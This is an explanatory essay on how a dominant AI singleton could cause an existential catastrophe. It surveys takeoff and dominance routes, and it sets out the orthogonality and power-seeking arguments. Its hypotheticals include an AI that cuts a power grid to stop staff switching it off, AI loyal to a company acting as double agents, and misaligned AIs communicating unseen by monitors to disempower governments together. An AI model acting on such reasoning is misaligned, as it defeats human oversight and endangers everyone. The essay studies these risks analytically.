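# Existential risk from a singleton: how a dominant AI could destroy civilisation deliberately or by accident

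## What is a singleton, and when would its failure be an existential catastrophe?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and uses it to discuss the long-run future of civilisation. An AI far more capable than people might gain this position, or might put a small group of people in it. If the AI or the group then did something ruinous, on purpose or by mistake, no rival power could stop it, and perhaps nobody could repair the damage.

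In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton could prevent internal or external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also gives an example with no central authority, a moral code that instructs its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, so it may spread to everybody. If it does, and is detailed enough to coordinate what society as a whole does, it amounts to a singleton.

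A singleton does not have to make everyone alike. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democracy, where people pursue their own goals under a common authority, and he imagines a machine that stays almost invisible in daily life while enforcing a few background conditions such as security. Singletons, he writes, "could be good, bad, or neutral". A good one could end arms races that a divided world cannot, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

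A *dominant AI* is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting as one, that is a singleton or that people use to form one. The usual candidate is a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Much depends on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers, or people generally, intend; an AI that does not is *misaligned*. This definition leaves open whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is therefore aligned with the tyrant but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

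### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, who called a risk existential if a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and severely limit its potential. The first half of this definition fits AI awkwardly, since a machine that killed every human would arguably be intelligent life from Earth itself. Bostrom still lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the causes of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count human extinction as existential on the explicit assumption that no successor would carry on what made humanity's future worth having.

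They also distinguish three outcomes that public debate often confuses. One is extinction, which means that no humans remain alive. A large enough asteroid impact could cause it, and so might an AI that destroyed the conditions people need to live. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

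After an irreversible collapse, the survivors can never rebuild. According to Bostrom, this might happen if a cataclysm destroyed present-day technology after earlier generations had used up the easiest-to-reach coal, oil and ores, leaving survivors without the materials they would need.

Humanity could be permanently disempowered without any disaster. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to AI systems that decide better or faster, until the institutions that could have taken those decisions back are too weak to do so. People could still be numerous, healthy and rich, but they would have permanently lost any real influence over the future.

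Bostrom gives a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as examples of extreme horrors that are not existential catastrophes, because humanity could eventually recover from them. A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) added that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population over the past century. His point was that existential catastrophes are bad mainly because they destroy the future, which a death count does not measure.

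The Reich is the example most relevant to singletons, because only its short life keeps it from counting as an existential catastrophe. Foreign armies or its own subjects can end a regime like that, but if it had a singleton's power to prevent every threat to itself, it might never end. A singleton's failure is therefore an existential catastrophe when the damage is drastic and neither the singleton nor anybody else can or will undo it. Many failures would not meet that condition. For example, a world republic might adopt a ruinous economic policy, vote it out ten years later and recover.

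Sienicki and Sienicki give recovery a place of its own in the arithmetic of risk. Let *p* be the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* the probability of then escaping all three permanent outcomes. Let *r* be the probability of reaching a permanent outcome with no such catastrophe on the way, as in gradual disempowerment. The total risk is

*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*.

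They put no numbers to it, but the formula helps to show what is special about a singleton. Even if rule by a single agency made disasters no more frequent, it could lower *Q* by removing the outsiders who might intervene or help to rebuild. To use invented figures, if *p* is 10 per cent and *Q* falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the first term rises from 1 to 5 per cent. A well-run singleton, however, might lower *p* by preventing wars. Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that permanence needs separate evidence. A society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will.

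### Catastrophes with survivors

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, and people or their descendants can survive in three of them. He defined the classes by reference to "posthumanity", roughly a civilisation with technology far beyond ours.

- A *bang* is sudden extinction, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. A fundamentalist movement might take over the world, secure itself against revolt by surveillance, and stop technological progress for ever.
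- In a *shriek*, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One way to get there is for a small group to control the first superintelligence and choose its goals to suit themselves.
- In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation drifts, slowly and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but vanished. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition that rewards whatever spreads fastest.

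Singletons appear in the first three classes, as a flawed superintelligence, a zealous world government and a small group with an obedient AI. The whimper is mostly a danger in a world without a singleton, because no one there has the power to stop competition.

By 2012 Bostrom had replaced these classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, and had conceded that the last two rest on value judgements. Whether humanity has died out or stopped developing is a factual question, but whether a rich and stable civilisation has wasted its potential depends on what one thinks that potential was for. A world run forever by the tenets of its founder's religion would look like a triumph to believers. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear even apart from this, and asks, among other things, whether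 it should be defined by a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice matters for singletons. If an immortal dictator could reform but almost certainly won't, a very good future is still possible, so humanity keeps its potential even though the expected value of its future is now very low. Expected value seems the better guide in practice, though using it requires someone to estimate how likely the dictator is to reform.

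### Whose intention?

The same catastrophe could result from malice, indifference or a blunder, and each would require different precautions. Several research groups have therefore sorted AI risks by intention. In the largest such effort, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and recorded whether people or an AI caused each one and whether the cause was intentional. Of the risks they could classify, 42 per cent came from AI systems and 38 per cent from human decisions, while intentional and unintentional causes accounted for 35 per cent each. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI systems together, but they gave each risk only one entry for cause and one for intention, so the repository cannot record cases where the people meant no harm but the AI did.

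*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), instead classifies harm by which party has the bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. The paper classes harm that the AI causes unknowingly as a mistake, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. This classification is more useful, but "knowingly" covers both an AI that aims at harm and one that merely foresees it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes closest to the classification needed for a dominant AI, because it divides loss-of-control scenarios by whether the AI actively undermines human control and, separately, by whether anyone designed or told it to.

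The classification below also separates whether the people in charge of the AI intended the harm from whether the AI itself did.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this dispute by offering a test that applies to behaviour. An agent intended an outcome its action caused if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

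Steps towards a goal also pass the test. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist, because it would skip that step if nobody were going to interfere. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If a man driving to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he has not killed his uncle intentionally.

Harm can thus relate to an AI's goals in four ways. It may be an *end*, or final goal, which the AI wants for its own sake. It may be a *means*, or instrumental goal, which the AI would drop if it could get what it wants another way. It may be a *foreseen side effect*, which the AI expects but does not need. Or it may be an *unforeseen side effect*.

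Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that criminal law draws similar lines. English law treats a means as fully intended, so a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption was still found to have intended to corrupt an official. English law is also stricter than Ward and colleagues about foreseen side effects. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money does not want to kill the passengers but knows that their deaths are virtually certain, and this "oblique" intent can be enough for murder. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal harm as a foreseen side effect than as an aim, which is a good reason to put foreseen side effects in a separate category.

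A single case can meet every condition for a singleton's failure to be an existential catastrophe. A dominant AI runs the world's electricity supply and permanently cuts off the cities. No independent supply exists, so civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

| What the collapse is to the AI | The people in charge intend it | The people in charge do not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| An end | Rulers train the AI to want the collapse for its own sake. | Training goes wrong and leaves the AI wanting the collapse for its own sake. |
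| A means | Rulers order the collapse, and the AI wants only to carry out orders. | The AI expects the staff to switch it off and cuts the power to stop them. |
| A foreseen side effect | Rulers who want the cities to fail order all power sent to their own factories. The AI wants the factories supplied and knows what will follow. | The owners ask for the highest possible factory output. The AI diverts all the power, knows what will follow, and gives it no weight. |
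| An unforeseen side effect | Rulers tell the AI, falsely, that every city has its own generators. | The AI shuts the grid down for repairs, and a fault that nobody knew of makes a restart impossible. |

In two of these boxes, the collapse is deliberate on the AI's part but an accident for its designers: the one where faulty training has left the AI wanting the collapse, and the one where it cuts the power to protect itself. The designers wanted a working grid, but the AI cut the power because a blackout served its own purposes. Their intentions can differ because developers train modern AI systems without writing out their goals and, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot fully predict or control how a trained model will behave. Ashton discusses the legal counterpart, the "hard AI crime", in which an algorithm has learned a harmful course of action that no owner or programmer asked for,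 and possibly nobody is criminally responsible.

The distinction also affects what rescuers would face. A hidden fault in the grid stays where it is while engineers look for it, but an AI that needs the cities dark has a reason to obstruct the engineers and to cut the power another way if they restore it. Both events are accidents from the designers' point of view, but calling them both accidents would hide this difference.

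Sienicki and Sienicki stress that catastrophe does not require a malevolent machine, and only the top row of the table describes an AI that aims to ruin civilisation as an end in itself. People can still be to blame for an accident. If owners know that their system has a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the grid and switch it on anyway, they do not intend the collapse, but a court might well call them reckless.

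Each box needs a different way to prevent the collapse. An AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would never cut the power to avoid being switched off, but it would still obey rulers who ordered a blackout of the cities, and it could still trigger the hidden fault by accident. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AI and the human misuse of aligned AI both carry a risk of catastrophe, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

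## How could one AI come to dominate the world?

An AI, or a group of people with an AI, could become a singleton by winning power over everybody else or by receiving it from them. Winning it would take what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough to gain complete world domination. Whoever had such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it did not use them to found a world government, though its monopoly may or may not have been enough to dominate the world.

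A decisive advantage might come from AI that speeds up AI research until one project is far ahead of the rest, or from an economy or army that outgrows all others. An AI could also come to dominate without such an advantage if governments willingly handed it their authority, or if many AI systems acted together as one.

### A lead that feeds on itself

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers disagreed about its speed. Luuk (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Bostrom reserved the term "fast takeoff" for a rise within minutes, hours or days, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project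 in front, because two rivals would rarely begin theirs within days of each other. If the rise took decades, he expected several projects to keep pace.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose believers expect the intelligence explosion to favour whoever starts first. In their view, AI systems will take over most AI research, so the supply of human experts will no longer limit its pace. The same systems will ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips. Each project will then advance as fast as its best AI allows, and the project with the best AI will pull further ahead every month.

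How much a lead is worth depends on the pace of the whole field. If capability doubles every *T* months, a project that is *L* months ahead of its rival leads by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

The middle row is closest to recent experience. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

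The calculation assumes that capability is a single quantity, that both projects follow the same curve, and that the follower stays the same number of months behind. It also leaves open how much power a given multiple of capability provides. A system that can finish tasks eight times as long is not eight times as powerful militarily. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of the linked processors that train and run AI) and China had about 15 per cent. The United States could not dictate to China despite this fivefold advantage in one of the main ingredients of AI.

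If both projects keep doubling at the same steady rate, the ratio between their capabilities never changes. The ratio grows when progress accelerates, because the leader reaches the faster phase first. Suppose that capability doubles once a year until AI can do AI research unaided, and once a month after that. When the leader reaches this point, it is 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. When the rival reaches it, the leader has doubled three more times and is 8 times as capable. The ratio would keep growing if the doublings kept getting faster, but if research hit limits and slowed, the rival would catch up just by continuing its work.

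### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining unpublished data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

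The published number rests on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that scale, METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's models also now score so high on many of the benchmarks that little room remains to measure progress. In METR's survey of public models later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

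METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take the central judgement largely on trust. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

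A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in effective research labour. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training computation and through better methods, so if methods alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so this speed-up takes about 4 to 9 times the labour when computing power for experiments stays the same. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra's final estimate is about 10, though it is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

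The same square-root formula also implies that a hundredfold increase in research labour would speed up the discovery of methods only tenfold, unless computing power for experiments grew too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks METR's findings only moderately support the view that progress would keep accelerating to superintelligence once AI research is fully automated, though he thinks they strongly support the view that full automation will come soon. A doubling of speed, mostly from extra labour, is enough to refute economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent even that, but the shortage could still slow progress later.

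*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, responded to the assessment with a different explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the first half of this account. It found that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic too, METR measured a one-time increase in speed, not the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed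 in late 2025, but it attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this, and the public evidence cannot settle which explanation is right.

Forecasters have changed their timelines substantially because of METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations, for example of research skill and of the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

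METR's estimate was the largest single influence on these forecasts, so they do not independently confirm it. The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they infer from METR's report three months later.

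### Would rivals catch up?

Leads in AI have so far been short. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?*, published in June, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI led the public Epoch index after 2024 and Anthropic later overtook it. At a four-month doubling time, a lead of a few months amounts to a factor of about two. However, public indices can miss part of the gap because companies keep stronger models in-house. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could look like steady progress with one jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included.

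The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one project could get far ahead of the whole world. He thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements that thousands of organisations make, sell and copy, so a project that improved itself in isolation would have to outdo all of them together. No single farm or factory controlled the great accelerations in growth that came with farming and industry. Hanson thinks another acceleration may come, in which the world economy doubles within months or even weeks, but he expects many firms to share in it.

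History only partly supports this argument. Britain industrialised first and then acquired the largest empire in history, though it never came close to being a singleton. The argument is also weaker for a company whose AI does most of its research, since such a company depends less on improvements from outside. If it stopped selling its best model, rivals would have less to study and copy.

Rivals could still steal the leading AI. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the finished model too. That would immediately wipe out a lead of months. The thief would still need computing power to run the model on a large scale, and America's advantage in computing power is easier to protect than a computer file. Countries with little computing power of their own are worse off. Segal warns that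 middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union might never catch up if advanced models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and also begin to improve themselves.

### Could a company overpower nations?

Cotra's essay describes how an enormous lead in AI might turn into power over others. As AI gets better at finding security flaws, committing fraud and directing drones, governments will need AI to defend themselves against it. They can manage this while several companies' systems are about equally good. But if the leading company's AI matches human researchers a few months before its rivals' AI does, the company's next systems might be so much better that neither human institutions nor rival AIs could defend against them. We might then have to rely entirely on the leading company's AI to protect us from that same AI.

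The company could then turn its lead into power in two ways. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and sell it to the police and the armed forces, so that the government came to depend on what were in effect double agents. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use a vast workforce of superintelligent copies to design weapons that threatened even the US military. In Cotra's account, both depend on how fast the takeoff is. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that they could not keep a private lead, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company.

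States still have ways to stop a company. Police can enter a data centre, and a government can nationalise the firm that owns it, which one reader of the essay thought more likely than a company's triumph. Segal describes a real dispute, in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of Anthropic's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, even as the company's model was supporting American military operations in Iran, so the episode fits both sides of the argument over whether a state could stop a company. Nationalisation would only transfer the advantage to a government, which could use the same AI to try to dominate other countries.

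A country could get ahead through economic growth as well as weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that it produces a tenth of the world's output and that its AI-run industry grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It would outproduce the rest of the world combined in nine to ten years. If its output doubled every year, it would take just over three. Nine years would give rivals time to copy the factories, cut off raw materials or form an alliance.

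### Experiments, factories and countermeasures

The physical world may not keep up with the AI. A new material or weapon needs tests, and a test takes as long for a genius as for anybody else. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, turns this into a simple model. An inventor has to choose which of many hypotheses to test next. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* would lead to progress. The chance that a given test is useful is

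β + (1 − β) × *r*.

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an ordinary inventor with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent of tests and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91 per cent. The superintelligence is therefore less than five times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses get rarer, but it can never exceed 9, the ratio of the two values of β. In Luuk's simulations, an inventor that always chose perfectly needed about 9 units of time to discover everything when tests were quick, and about 900 when each test took a hundred times as long.

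Much of this result follows from the model's assumption that intelligence helps only in choosing between tests. A real superintelligence might run thousands of tests at once, design more informative ones, or replace some with simulation. Luuk also accepts that the need for experiments would slow an AI only slightly where they are digital, and not at all if the AI already had the knowledge it needed and lacked only access to dangerous equipment. Much of AI research is digital, so a project could still gain a large lead in AI but then need years to turn it into factories and weapons.

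Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the path from better AI to victory into stages. A country must build and deploy the AI, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and then have a plan for using that advantage to defeat an opponent who is trying to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in only a limited number of contests, because there are bottlenecks outside AI and opponents take countermeasures. He adds that superiority in AI may be too small and too brief to decide much. That is plausible while a lead means having AI that is twice as capable. It would be much less plausible if capability doubled every month, although the bottlenecks and countermeasures would remain.

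### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A nuclear-armed country can threaten terrible damage even when it is losing. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to bring dominance think it would remove this protection. They imagine missile defences that stop retaliation, cyberattacks that disable it, and automated factories that make thousands of interceptors. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

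An attacker that must stop every one of a rival's nuclear warheads needs to be extremely reliable. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per warhead, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one gets through. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real arsenal, and the rival can add warheads or hide them better. However, the failures might not be independent. One successful attack on the system that transmits launch orders could disable every weapon together, and the attacker's chances would then be much better than this calculation implies. Deterrence could also fail because a misaligned AI might not care about losing its cities.

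Rivals could try to stop an AI project before it is used to attack them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any foreign project that seems close to giving its owner a monopoly of power, and they think this threat could deter everyone from trying. Sabotage only works if the rival notices in time. An intelligence explosion could be harder to notice than the construction of a warship, which takes years and is visible from space. It might take only months, inside data centres that look no different from outside. METR needed a company's cooperation to estimate how fast the company's research was going, and could then publish only part of what it learned.

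According to a summary by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, a 2026 strategy paper by RAND, an American research institute, lists among its main uncertainties whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage through AI and whether a state can suppress its rivals' AI programmes. RAND does not assume an answer to either question, and recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, though his summary does not take a side on these questions.

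### Authority that people hand over

An AI would face none of these obstacles if governments willingly handed it one decision after another. Competition encourages each handover. If an AI commands a rival's air defences and reacts in seconds, a general who insists on human approval may lose the battle. Cotra expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against the others.

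The AI would not have to be superintelligent. Luuk points out that an agent with decisive authority can have enormous effects with little intelligence or understanding. His simulations also suggest that handing authority to an AI would speed it up by removing delays for approval. In the digital setting, a superintelligence finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary agent, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow outside approval.

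Dependence on AI would not create a singleton if each country relied on a different AI. The world would then be multipolar, as it is when each country relies on its own army. One AI would dominate only if most countries relied on it, or on copies of it that act together, and could no longer switch. Many governments are trying to avoid this. Segal describes a movement for "AI sovereignty", in which states seek control over their own chips, data centres and models, but he doubts that this is realistic for middle powers, let alone for poorer countries.

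### Many systems acting as one

Separate AIs could also form a singleton by agreement. Cotra imagines badly misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces. Because developers train them in broadly similar ways, both may have learned to undermine human control. Even if their goals differed, each could get more of what it wants by helping the other disempower both governments than by fighting for its own government. *AI 2027* describes such a bargain.

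AI systems that tried to take over together would have to communicate without alerting the people who monitor them, and each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement once humans had lost control. Copies of a single model might find this easier than unrelated systems would, if they all wanted the same outcome. Copies that each wanted to be in charge would be rivals. The alliance would also have to last to produce a singleton. If the partners went to war after the takeover, humanity might have lost its power without a singleton having formed. If they found a way to enforce their agreement permanently, they would in effect be a singleton to the people they ruled.

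### Is a singleton likely to form eventually?

Bostrom expects intelligent life from Earth to form a singleton eventually, with or without a sudden leap in AI. In a 2005 paper, he points to a long trend in human organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nations to alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues far enough, it ends in a single order. He also argues that better surveillance and communication could make a singleton easier to establish and keep stable, and that a breakthrough such as superintelligence might let whoever had it first impose one.

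In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that an AI would be more likely than people to use a decisive lead. A country's leaders may have moral scruples, be satisfied with what they have, doubt that they are really ahead, or fear that their own army will turn on them. A machine with an unlimited appetite for resources and reliable copies of itself in every post would have fewer reasons to hold back.

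The historical trend towards larger political units is the weakest of these grounds. It has often reversed. Empires have broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because colonies became independent. Even if the trend continued, the last merger might not happen, since two or three great powers can balance one another for a long time. A stronger reason follows from the definition of a singleton. If a singleton could really prevent all threats to itself, it would last once it formed, so the world would stay divided only if no new weapon or crisis ever produced one.

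## Why does the danger depend on alignment?

If nobody can remove a singleton, people's future depends on its goals. A dominant AI whose goals included human welfare could prevent wars and otherwise leave people alone. Without that goal, it could ruin civilisation while pursuing something else. Many researchers fear that an AI powerful enough to dominate the world would turn against humanity unless its developers had solved alignment first.

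The argument that misaligned AI is dangerous starts from the claim that an AI can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, the AI will usually find resources, its own survival and freedom from interference useful. Training rewards behaviour, so it may leave an AI with goals that its developers never intended. Once such an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with people, it no longer has a reason to cooperate with them.

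The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They argue that whether an AI has reason to seek power depends on its design and the constraints around it.

### Can a superintelligence want anything at all?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with an arbitrarily intelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. On this view, intelligence is skill in finding ways to achieve a goal, and the same skill can serve different goals. A chess program, for example, looks for moves that lead to a high score. If its programmer reverses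 the sign of the score, the program will use the same search to look for losing moves.

Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths reject the thesis because they think a mind much more intelligent than ours would discover what is worth wanting and, if rational, would want it. But people often do things they know are wrong, and an AI might likewise understand ethics perfectly without caring about it.

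A better objection is that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while the danger depends on which ones developers are likely to build. An AI trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. Gallow thinks this concern is fair, and sets it aside only to see how much the rest of the argument can prove. Orthogonality means that we cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals, but it does not by itself make bad ones likely.

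### Would it want power?

An AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi and an AI whose goal is to cure malaria would both benefit from more computers, and neither could pursue its goal if somebody switched it off. Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for this tendency of agents with very different final goals to share many instrumental goals. The instrumental goals he lists are survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often treat most of these as forms of power.

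Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world, and many would dislike doing so.

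Gallow adds that pursuing something has drawbacks, even if having it would help. Being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology or the atoms in your body, since doing so would delay the milk.

One might answer that a superintelligence could get power so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's goals. He is right about moral drawbacks, which remain serious for an AI that cares about people, however clever it is. But greater ability reduces the time an AI needs and its risk of failure, and both matter to agents with almost any goal.

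Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the frightening conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting the means to any goal it has. This seems correct once the goal has changed, but an AI that foresees the change still has the old goal and can serve it by preventing the change.

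### What does the power-seeking theorem prove?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) analyses part of this dispute mathematically. It studies agents in a simplified world with a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent always acts to collect the most reward possible over time.

A small decision tree shows how the theorem works. An agent can switch itself off permanently, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. Suppose these four final states have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, in some order. There are 24 possible orders.

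| Choice now | Choices later | Orders that make it the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | None | 6 of 24 |
| Stay on | A, B or C | 18 of 24 |

The agent should switch itself off only if being off carries the reward of 10, which is true of a quarter of the orders.

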